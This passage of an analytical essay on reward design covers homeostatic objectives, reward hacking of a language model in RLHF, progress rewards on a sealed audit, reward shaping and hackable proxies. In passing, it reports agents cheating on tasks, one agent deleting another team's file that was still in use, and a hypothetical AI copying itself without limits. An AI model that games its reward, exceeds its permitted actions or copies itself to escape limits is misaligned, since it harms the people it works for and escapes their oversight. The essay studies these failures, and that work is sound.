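Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that an AI should have many such needs. If $x_i$ is the current level of need $i$, $s_i$ its target and $w_i$ its importance, a simple version of the proposed objective is

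$$U=-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-s_i)^2.$$

The squares prevent a surplus of one thing from making up for a lack of another. Suppose an agent needs 10 units each of food and water. An objective that adds up the units gives 20 of food and no water the same score as 10 of each. With the formula above and equal weights, the balanced diet scores 0 and the unbalanced one scores −200.

Pihlakas expects an agent of this kind to do its task and then rest. An AI with a target of 100 paperclips would make roughly that many and have little reason to make more. It should also resist shutdown or new instructions less, because it gains little by defending a target it has already reached. For goals without a natural target, such as accumulating money, Pihlakas's later *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes diminishing returns. In the BioBlue tests by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, however, language models often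 drifted into unlimited maximising even when they understood their targets.

The essay lists several unsolved problems. An agent that kept food and water in balance at every moment would spend most of its time walking between them. An agent might also spend all its effort on a target it can never reach. Some needs return, as a person's appetite for novelty does the next day, so an agent can keep earning reward from them, though only at a limited rate. The way a designer combines different measures can also reintroduce the problem that Goodhart's law describes. With squared penalties, a shortfall of 10 on one measure adds 100 to the penalty, but the same shortfall spread evenly over ten measures adds only 10. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by dividing one large harm into many small ones.

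In the forum discussion of the essay, one commenter asked what would stop a moderate agent from building an immoderate one. The commenter imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is lazy, meaning it incurs a small penalty for every thought and action. Laziness keeps it from building a fortress around the bin to make the count slightly more secure. But it could rent a server, copy its code without the laziness, and let the copy build the fortress. The commenter argued that giving the AI other goals would not help, because it could pursue them while the copy worked.

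Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and described homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient. But Pihlakas disputed that making the copy would have no downside for the agent, because the original would be accountable for whatever the copy did. Pihlakas also argued that a properly built copy would share the original's other goals and take account of any harm the fortress did to those goals. And an order for 100 paperclips usually means that somebody will come to collect them, so guarding them forever would defeat the purpose of the order.

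This answers only part of the objection. Accountability deters the agent only if it cares about being held to account, and a copy shares the original's limits only if the original chooses to build it that way. A reward that fades with success does not guarantee either condition. Another commenter supported the design for agents of roughly human intelligence that work at human speed and cannot copy themselves in large numbers, which seems a fair description of where it might work. A third suggested giving a model five quite different tasks at once during training, so that it learns to leave each task once it is thoroughly done.

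### Limits on reward in language-model training

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested limited rewards against an exploit that a language model had learned. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model, on scores from a *reward model*, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. When the raw score was the reward, scores kept rising while the answers got worse. After one pass through the training data, the average answer had more than doubled in length. In a comparison adjusted for length, DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model used as a judge, preferred the new answers to the starting model's only 0.1 percent of the time.

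Their remedy passes the score through an S-shaped curve:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}},$$

where $r$ is the score of the model's answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer. The reward rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1, so an extreme score earns hardly more than a good one. With this reward the model won 70.8 percent of comparisons.

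A version of the moving baseline did not help. When Fu and colleagues subtracted the running average of past scores and divided by their running standard deviation, the model won 0.03 percent of comparisons. When they cut off scores more than one standard deviation from the running average, it won none. This is probably because the average rises with the scores, so the model can keep gaining by raising them. When they rescaled each score between the lowest and highest so far, the model won 67.0 percent. That rule keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and each new record reduces the reward for a further point of score.

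These results support limiting the reward for a single answer. They do not test a discount for repetition, because the S-shaped curve gives the same answer the same reward every time. Part of the benefit seems to come from steadier training. Large rewards destabilize the *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, and the S-shaped curve helped less with GRPO, a training method without a critic.

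### Reward for progress on a sealed test

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) gives the most exact form of the protective argument, as a theorem. It builds on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent when its model of the world gets better at predicting. Mittal and Gupta measure this improvement on a *sealed audit*, a fixed distribution of test cases that the agent can neither select nor alter.

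The model's *loss* on a test case is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Confident correct predictions have a loss near zero. If $\theta_t$ is the model after step $t$ and $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ is its average loss on the sealed audit, the reward is

$$r_t=\mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal{E}(\theta_t).$$

This is signed progress, with improvement measured as a fall in loss. Adding up the rewards gives

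$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_{T-1})-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)\big)=\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T).$$

With signed progress, the intermediate terms always cancel, so the total reward equals the starting loss minus the final loss. An agent therefore gains nothing by forgetting and relearning the same material. The total reward also has a ceiling, because the loss cannot fall below some minimum.

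The cancellation is exact only without a time discount. At $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that gains 1 now and loses it 100 steps later still has a discounted total of about 0.63. Keramati and Gutkin saw the same cancellation as a reason to use a time discount. Without one, a homeostatic agent's total reward depends only on its first and last states, so it could go dangerously hungry for a while without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate in the end.

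In practice a designer has only a finite panel of $n$ test cases, so the measured loss differs somewhat from the true one. Let $\Delta$ be the largest such error for any model the agent could reach. At worst, the panel makes the first model look worse than it is by $\Delta$ and the last model look better by $\Delta$. Measured reward therefore satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)+2\Delta.$$

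The allowance of $2\Delta$ does not grow with the length of training, because the errors in between cancel along with everything else. When the agent can reach only $N$ different models and losses lie between 0 and $R$, a standard bound gives

$$\Delta\le R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 models, losses up to 4.6 and a panel of 512 cases, that makes the allowance about 0.94 at 95 percent confidence. A panel 100 times as large would reduce it to about 0.09. In Mittal and Gupta's measurements, the error shrank in proportion to $n^{-0.527}$, close to the predicted square root.

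A further theorem limits the reward an agent can earn from noise under signed progress. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors may spend all its time watching television static, since static never becomes predictable. Under signed progress, the total reward from a random source is at most the starting loss minus the source's *entropy*, the uncertainty that no amount of learning removes, because the average loss cannot fall below the entropy. For a fair coin, the entropy is about 0.69. A model that begins by giving heads a 90 percent chance has an average loss of about 1.20, so it can earn at most 0.51 by learning about the coin.

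Mittal and Gupta compared this reward with others on small grid puzzles. Over 5,000 training steps, the agent used the reward to choose what to practise from 24 families of puzzles with a learnable rule and 8 families of pure noise. One alternative rewarded plain prediction error. Another, random network distillation (RND), rewarded inputs on which the agent could not yet predict the output of a fixed random network. A third, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), rewarded errors in predicting features of the next state. The table shows averages over 20 runs with each reward. Accuracy is the share of relevant grid cells that the model filled in correctly.

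| Reward or rule for choosing puzzles | Accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on the sealed audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Only learnable puzzles | 0.391 | 0% |

Signed progress did better than prediction error and ICM in every run, and better than RND in 17 of 20, but its lead over random choice was small. ICM spent less time on noise than signed progress did and still learned less, so avoiding noise was not enough to learn well. The experiment is stronger evidence against rewarding raw prediction error than for rewarding signed progress.

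### How the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the agent loses reward for declines. Mittal and Gupta had a model alternate between a better and a worse state. Signed progress, which counts declines as negative, added up to −0.072, matching the real change. Clipped progress, which counts declines as zero, added up to 1.417 because of the same flaw that allowed the StarCraft shield trick.

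The limit also depends on a fixed test. When the researchers measured progress on data the agent had selected, it scored 29 to 30, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on the sealed audit, so the agent's data overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40. When the choice of data was most biased, performance on the sealed audit got slightly worse.

A model with enough capacity can memorise the test. One model trained directly on a panel of 24 cases appeared to improve by 2.39, but it got worse by 1.50 on fresh cases. Here $\Delta$ is so large that the inequality, though still true, gives no useful guarantee. This seriously restricts its use for large neural networks, which can memorise a great deal.

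The agent doesn't even need to see the test cases. In another experiment, an attacker with a budget of 8,000 queries saw only the scores from a reused panel of 200 cases and adjusted its model in response. Measured progress exceeded progress on fresh cases by 3.24, against an allowance of 1.64. The gap exceeded the allowance in all 20 runs, but in none when the panel held 3,200 cases or more.

Several ways of releasing less information also stopped the attack. Scoring each attempt on a fresh sample of cases reduced the gap to 1.37. Rounding the scores, releasing a score only once, or using the Ladder reduced it to zero. The Ladder is a method from machine-learning competitions that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best earlier one. It resembles a best-so-far reward, but it is used here to protect the measurement, not to shape the agent's incentives.

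If all the conditions hold, the agent's total reward can exceed its real improvement on the sealed measure by at most $2\Delta$. Mittal and Gupta call a reward with such a limit "Goodhart-resistant", but they state that the theorem does not guarantee that the audit captures everything the designer cares about. In one of their tests, rescaling a model's confidence changed its loss but not its accuracy. A designer who wanted more correct answers could therefore reward a real fall in loss and see no gain in accuracy. Similarly, a boat in CoastRunners that learns to circle the lagoon does improve its score, and a reward based on signed progress on that score would count the whole improvement.

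## The view that the proxy problem stays as it was

Two designers might both reward a boat for hitting targets, one because they want it to finish a race and the other because they want it to knock over targets in a demolition show. If both add the same repetition discount, the boat gets the same rewards and learns the same behaviour in both cases. If the discount leads the boat to finish the race, it helps the first designer but defeats the second designer's purpose.

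The core of the sceptical argument is that a repetition discount adds no information about what the designer wants. The discount is calculated from past proxy scores, and those scores do not distinguish between two designers who want different things. A discount may change what the agent does, although some do not.

### Signed progress and the best policy

Signed progress is the clearest case. Suppose the agent goes on making attempts forever, with a time discount $\gamma$ below 1 and results that stay within some range. Counted from the first attempt, its return under the plain reward is

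$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t.$$

Under signed progress its return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}(r_t-r_{t-1})=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_{t-1}.$$

The first sum on the right is $G$. The second begins with $r_0$ and then contains the same results as $G$, each one step later, so it equals $r_0+\gamma G$. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}(r_t-r_{t-1})=(1-\gamma)\,G-r_0.$$

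The starting level $r_0$ does not depend on what the agent does, and $1-\gamma$ is a positive constant. Policies therefore rank in the same order by their return under signed progress as by their plain return.

Signed progress gives no reward for a repeated result, but it can still favor the lagoon over the race course. Suppose each circuit of the lagoon scores 30, each lap of the race course scores 20, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Under the plain reward, circling forever is worth 300 and racing forever is worth 200. Under signed progress, the boat earns 30 for its first circuit or 20 for its first lap, and nothing for repeating either. Once in the lagoon, it has no reason to leave, because switching to the race course would lose it 10 points.

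The result holds only over a long horizon. If the run ends after $T$ attempts, the return under signed progress has an extra term, $\gamma^T r_T$, which gives the last result more weight. Without a time discount, the earlier results cancel and only the last one counts, which is the same cancellation used in the sealed-test theorem. An agent with three attempts would then choose results of 0, 0 and 6 over 5, 5 and 5, although the plain reward totals 6 for the first set and 15 for the second.

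The identity is a special case of a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. They studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Their extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\varphi(s')-\varphi(s),$$

where the *potential* $\varphi$ can be any function of the state. The potentials cancel along the way, so every policy that starts in $s_0$ gets the same total extra reward, $-\varphi(s_0)$, and the best policies stay the best. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other extra reward for moving between states has this guarantee in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of the theorem. An agent going round in a loop may collect extra reward at every step, but it cannot raise its discounted total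 by looping.

Signed progress fits this form if the potential is the latest result:

$$r_t-r_{t-1}=(1-\gamma)\,r_t+\big(\gamma r_t-r_{t-1}\big).$$

The first term is the plain reward on a smaller scale, and the bracket is a shaping reward.

### Bonuses that depend on the agent's history

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the states an agent has already visited. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed during training. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats learning as a decision problem in which the state includes all the agent's experience. They prove that an extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has the potential form on that experience.

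They also prove that, in ordinary training, if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, its increases must eventually become tiny. The extra reward can then no longer make a clearly worse policy look best. A record of the agent's best result so far is one such potential.

Lidayan and Russell's group tested such a record on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag, and it has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. When the researchers added a bonus for distance from the valley floor, the agent learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed that exploit but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far removed the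 exploit and sped up learning.

This is good evidence that rewarding records can aid learning. But the guarantee applies to the reward the designer adds the bonus to, and in Mountain Car that reward was sound. If it had been a faulty proxy, adding the bonus would have preserved the fault, by the same theorem. In short runs, the agent may also gain by ending with a large bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes methods that prevent this by subtracting the accumulated bonuses at the last step.

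### Best-so-far rewards and lucky scores

When a best-so-far reward replaces the plain reward, it can change the best policy. If $m_t$ is the highest result up to attempt $t$, the reward is $m_t-m_{t-1}$, and the algebra above gives a return of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}m_t-r_0.$$

The agent acts as if it received its current record at every step, and it loses nothing when a result falls below that record. This can make the proxy problem worse when scores are noisy.

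Suppose that every behaviour is equally good, and that each score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected amount by which the best of $n$ scores exceeds the true value is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n f(x)F(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability density of a noise value $x$ and $F(x)$ is the probability that the noise is below $x$. The formula allows any one of the $n$ scores to be the highest while the other $n-1$ fall below it. The answer is about 1.5 after 10 tries, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000. An agent that starts at the true value earns almost exactly this much reward for luck alone. Under the plain reward, good and bad luck tend to cancel.

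A best-so-far reward can even favour a worse behaviour if that behaviour's scores vary more. If one behaviour has a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a true value of −0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, then after 10 tries the expected record is about 1.5 for the better behaviour and 2.6 for the worse one. The plain reward would favour the better behaviour.

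Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional form of Goodhart's law is usually mild, because selecting for a high score still advances the goal somewhat. The best-so-far reward also encourages risk-taking, which can remove that benefit. A designer could average several trials before recognising a record, but the protection would come from better measurement, not the discount.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

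Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when getting more proxy reward could mean doing worse on the true objective. They call the two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In their example, someone wants a robot to clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen and cares equally about all three. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If it gets a reward for the attic and bedroom, this cannot happen, provided that the robot either always cleans a room or never does.

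Even this case is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic on one day in ten earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen every day. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives all policies the same value.

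When policies can depend on the past, a proxy is unhackable only if it places every policy at the same point between worst and best as the true objective does. An unhackable proxy shares some best policy and some worst policy with the true objective. Suppose another policy lies 70 percent of the way from worst to best on the true objective but only 50 percent of the way on the proxy. An agent could follow the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst policy otherwise, scoring 60 percent on both scales. This mixture does worse than the other policy on the true objective but earns more proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable. A similar mixture exists whenever the two scales disagree about a policy.

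Skalse and colleagues consider only rewards that depend on the current state and action, which excludes most repetition discounts. But if the designer includes the achievement history in the state, and the number of possible histories is finite, the theorem also applies to the discounted reward. A count discount may remove the incentive for the boat to circle the lagoon, but unless the discounted reward ranks policies exactly as the designer does, it puts some other pair of policies in the wrong order.

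That standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because the misranked pair might involve behaviour that no agent would learn. They also show that if an agent has only a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective.

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric account of how training can go wrong. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in it. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both improve at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, further training moves it along that face, which can reduce the true reward.

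Signed progress over an infinite horizon ranks all policies the same way as the plain proxy. In this picture, two rewards do that only when the angle between them is zero, so both point in the same direction. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the progress reward smaller, which weakens the incentive if training also rewards randomness, but the designer could get the same effect by scaling down the plain reward.

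Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments with randomly chosen true objectives and proxies, then increased how hard the agent pursued the proxy. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, performance on the true objective rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random and the environments small and artificial, the figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

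They also derived a rule for stopping in time. If $\theta$ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between proxy and objective, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the fastest possible rate of gain. With an angle of 30 degrees, training stops once the rate of gain falls below half its maximum. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

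The stopping rule, unlike a fading reward, uses $\theta$, an outside judgement of how wrong the proxy could be. If that judgement is too optimistic, the protection can fail completely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation.

Current AI agents do cheat, though hackable proxies need not lead to cheating in practice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. One agent that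 had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

These figures depend on what testers count as cheating and how much of it they detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its estimates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The results show that the gap persists, but they don't show whether a repetition discount would narrow it, because neither set of tests compares training with and without one.

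### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, only some of which the agent's proxy covers. If the agent settles at a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a covered one.

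Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. If no level can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. The system instead sets revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. A platform that began with levels of 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, would be worse off.

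Diminishing returns do not change this. If the reward were the sum of the square roots of revenue and engagement, each further unit would add less reward, but the agent would end up at exactly the same point. The theorem covers any continuous proxy that always increases with the attributes it measures. It does not cover a homeostatic reward, because that reward stops increasing at its target, but a homeostatic reward also gives the agent no reason to protect diversity or well-being.

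Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the harm has no limit, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this condition misses what matters. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Pursuing happiness as far as resources allow gives a total of about 4.25, with no beauty left. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Both worlds meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, so it cannot explain why only one of them loses. The condition also excludes any true objective with a worst possible level, although a proxy for such an objective can fail too.

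Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves things worse than doing nothing. It seems easier to accept, since it requires only that the world already contains something important that the proxy misses. Its weakness is that it concerns only the end point, and a proxy might do a lot of good before then.

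Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid the loss by repeatedly changing which attributes the proxy covers. Neth objects that the designer would have to know how much each attribute currently matters, information that a proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. A repetition discount also changes the reward over time, but it does so according to past proxy scores, so it cannot avoid the loss in this way. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. Even that requires some independent view of the true objective, and the harm may take time to appear.

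Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a proxy would need to contain. They consider a highly capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes, where an outcome is a whole history of events. Under their assumptions, a proxy that keeps such an agent above a safety threshold $a$ must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right]$$

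bits of information about the true objective. Here $b$ is slightly above the average value of the outcome when a capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's, and $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ reflects the need for alternatives, since any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible. With $a=0.5$, $b=0.001$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits.

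This quantifies the story of the two boat designers. A repetition-discounted reward is still a function of the whole history, so the same minimum applies to it. If the designer computes the discount from the proxy with a standard formula, the result cannot contain more information about the true objective than the proxy did.

The calculation assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This seems far too pessimistic, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups must still be independent. They also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can do some good with a proxy that contains very little information. This works because the limits keep the agent close to harmless default behaviour, which a repetition discount does not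 do.

### What count discounts can change

Defenders can reply that a count discount changes the best policy, so the result for signed progress does not cover it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a small example of how much this can matter. An agent moves between three states. In the common state, it gets a true reward of 0 and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the means state, where it gets a reward of −1 and can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the end state, gets a large reward, and then returns to the common state.

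Suppose the end has a reward of 100 and the wait in the common state averages 1,000 steps. The best policy never lingers at the means and earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5, perhaps because people value it for what it leads to. Under this proxy, staying at the means forever earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 0.1, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends can have this effect, and that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce the confusion.

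With a time discount of 0.99, an agent rewarded for signed progress would stay at the means. A best-so-far reward would give it another 95 for reaching the end, but only once, so it would gain nothing by going round again.

A count discount gives the agent a reason to keep moving. Suppose the reward for each state depends on how often the agent has been there, and the agent maximises its total reward over a very long run. With a discount of $1/\sqrt n$, it maximises that total by spending about 2,500 steps at the means for each visit to the end. This raises its true reward from −1 to about −0.7 per step, which is still poor. With the steeper discount $1/n^2$, it spends only about 7 steps at the means per visit to the end and earns a true reward of about 0.09 per step, close to the best possible.

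The discount adds no information about the true objective. The proxy already gave the end 20 times as much reward as the means, but under the plain reward the agent could outweigh this difference by collecting the smaller reward much more often. The steeper discount reduces the reward for repetition enough to prevent this. If the proxy gave the end no reward, the agent would stay at the means under either count discount, because even a tiny reward is better than none.

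## Whether the goal itself loses value with repetition

Someone who wants a map of a coastline has little use for a second photograph of the same bay. A reward that is smaller for the second photograph matches that goal better than one that stays the same every time. A repetition discount can therefore carry information about the true objective, if the designer chose it because repeated results lose value toward that objective in the same way.

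Running experiments is another goal that diminishes. If an unknown quantity and the error in each measurement are both normally distributed with the same spread, the $n$th measurement adds

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n+1}{n}$$

bits of information. The first measurement is worth 0.5 bits, the second 0.29 and the tenth 0.07. Discoveries lose value even faster, since finding the same thing again is worth little beyond confirming that it is there.

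Other goals keep their full value when repeated. The thousandth safe aircraft landing matters as much as the first. Whether the value falls can depend on what counts as a repeat. A hospital could sensibly give full credit for each new patient but discount repeat treatments of the same patient, because treating someone who has already recovered is worth nothing.

### What a mismatch costs

Suppose a robot has time for 100 tasks a day. Each delivery has a true value of 1, but the $n$th delivery earns a reward of $1/\sqrt n$. The robot can also sort returned parcels, which has a true value of 0.2 and earns a reward of 0.2 every time. The 25th delivery earns 0.2 and the 26th would earn about 0.196. After 25 deliveries, sorting earns the robot more reward, so it switches, even though another delivery would still be worth five times as much.

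If the robot makes 25 deliveries and sorts 75 times, it earns a reward of about 23.6 for a day whose true value is 40. A full day of deliveries would have a true value of 100 but earn only 18.6. If the count also carries over to the next day, the robot stops delivering, and each later day has a true value of 20.

The reverse error is to give a constant reward for a goal that loses value with repetition. Suppose the robot inspects a pipe instead, and the $n$th inspection is worth $1/\sqrt n$ but always earns a reward of 1. The robot then inspects the same pipe 100 times. The table compares both errors, with sorting available in every case.

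| True worth of the $n$th repeat | Pay for it | Repeats out of 100 tasks | True worth of the day | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Always 1 | $1/n^2$ | 2 | 21.6 | 100 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | Always 1 | 100 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| 1 the first time, then 0 | Always 1 | 100 | 1 | 20.8 |

The steep discount $1/n^2$ made finishing the boat race more rewarding than circling the lagoon, but here it does more harm than the gentle discount. A strong discount is therefore not a safe choice for a designer who is unsure whether the goal loses value with repetition. A constant reward isn't safe either, as the last row shows.

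### Diminishing returns as the stated goal

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose true objective diminishes. They describe the objective by a function $F$ that gives the total value of a set of visited states. The function is *submodular* if, whenever a set $A$ is contained in a larger set $B$ and $v$ is a state outside $B$,

$$F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{v\})-F(B).$$

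In words, a new state adds at least as much to a short record of visits as to a longer record that contains the short one. If a drone photographs 10 square kilometres and has already covered 6 of them from neighbouring positions, the photograph adds only 4. A discount based on visit counts would not reduce the reward here, because the drone has never been in exactly that position before. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to collect a set number of each kind of fruit, and once it has enough bananas, the next one earns nothing.

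Planning for a goal that loses value with repetition is much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent's best way to continue depends on which places it has already visited, not only on where it is now. A planner could include the record of visits in the state, but with 100 places there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of visited places.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, unless a common assumption in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible total, even 1 percent, on every problem of this kind. This is true even when the outcome of every action is certain. The proof uses the known hard problem of finding a route of limited length that collects the most value when the value of each stop depends on the others.

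The problem is difficult because the agent has to travel between places. If it could choose any $k$ places freely, it could repeatedly pick the place that added the most value. A 1978 result shows that this greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the best total. The guarantee doesn't hold when the agent has to travel, because the most valuable next stop may take it far from the other valuable places.

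Their method, SubPO, applies the greedy idea to training. The agent's reward at each step is the *marginal gain*, the amount that the new state adds to $F$ given everything visited so far. Training then follows the gradient

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\left(\sum_{j=i}^{H-1}F(s_{j+1}\mid\tau_{0:j})-b(\tau_{0:i})\right)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total value, $H$ is the number of steps, $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the chosen action and $F(s_{j+1}\mid\tau_{0:j})$ is the marginal gain after the visits $\tau_{0:j}$. For each action, the program adds up the gains that came after it and subtracts $b$, an estimate of their usual total. If the result is positive, the action becomes more likely. Subtracting $b$ makes learning steadier without changing the goal.

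The marginal gain is the signed progress on the running total $F$. Since $F$ never falls in these problems, rewarding clipped progress or improvement on the best total so far would give exactly the same rewards. These three rules can behave very differently on a noisy or reversible score, but they agree when the score is the amount of ground covered, and their rewards add up to the true objective.

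SubPO has guarantees in two special cases. If the agent can move from any state to any other in a single step with near certainty, a version of the method gets at least 63 percent of the best total, as in the classic result. The other guarantee depends on the *curvature* $c$, the largest share of its value that a state can lose because of other visits. SubPO gets at least a share $1-c$ of the best total, so if repeats always keep 70 percent of their value, it gets at least 70 percent. For a map, where a repeat can be worth nothing, $c$ is 1 and the guaranteed share is zero.

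The experiments compared SubPO with the same training method using a reward that gave the full value of each state on every visit. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests in Cameroon's Kagwene sanctuary, the agent with the constant reward stayed over one area with many nests, while SubPO covered the important areas. A simulated ant robot learned to stand still under the constant reward and to explore under SubPO. These are clear cases of the reverse error, but the comparisons were bound to favour SubPO to some extent because the researchers judged both agents by the diminishing objective.

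In a building with two rooms, an agent that chose its actions using only its current position and the time explored mostly one room, while an agent that could also see its record of visits learned to explore both. The difference was small in fruit collection.

How well the reward matches the goal depends on the task. In one experiment, a racing car received a reward for each new patch of track its camera saw, and SubPO learned to drive it around a circuit with 13 turns. With the constant reward, the car barely moved. Coverage worked as a proxy for driving because the task was a single lap. On a second lap, the car would see nothing new and receive no reward, although a designer who wanted an endurance racer would value that lap as much as the first.

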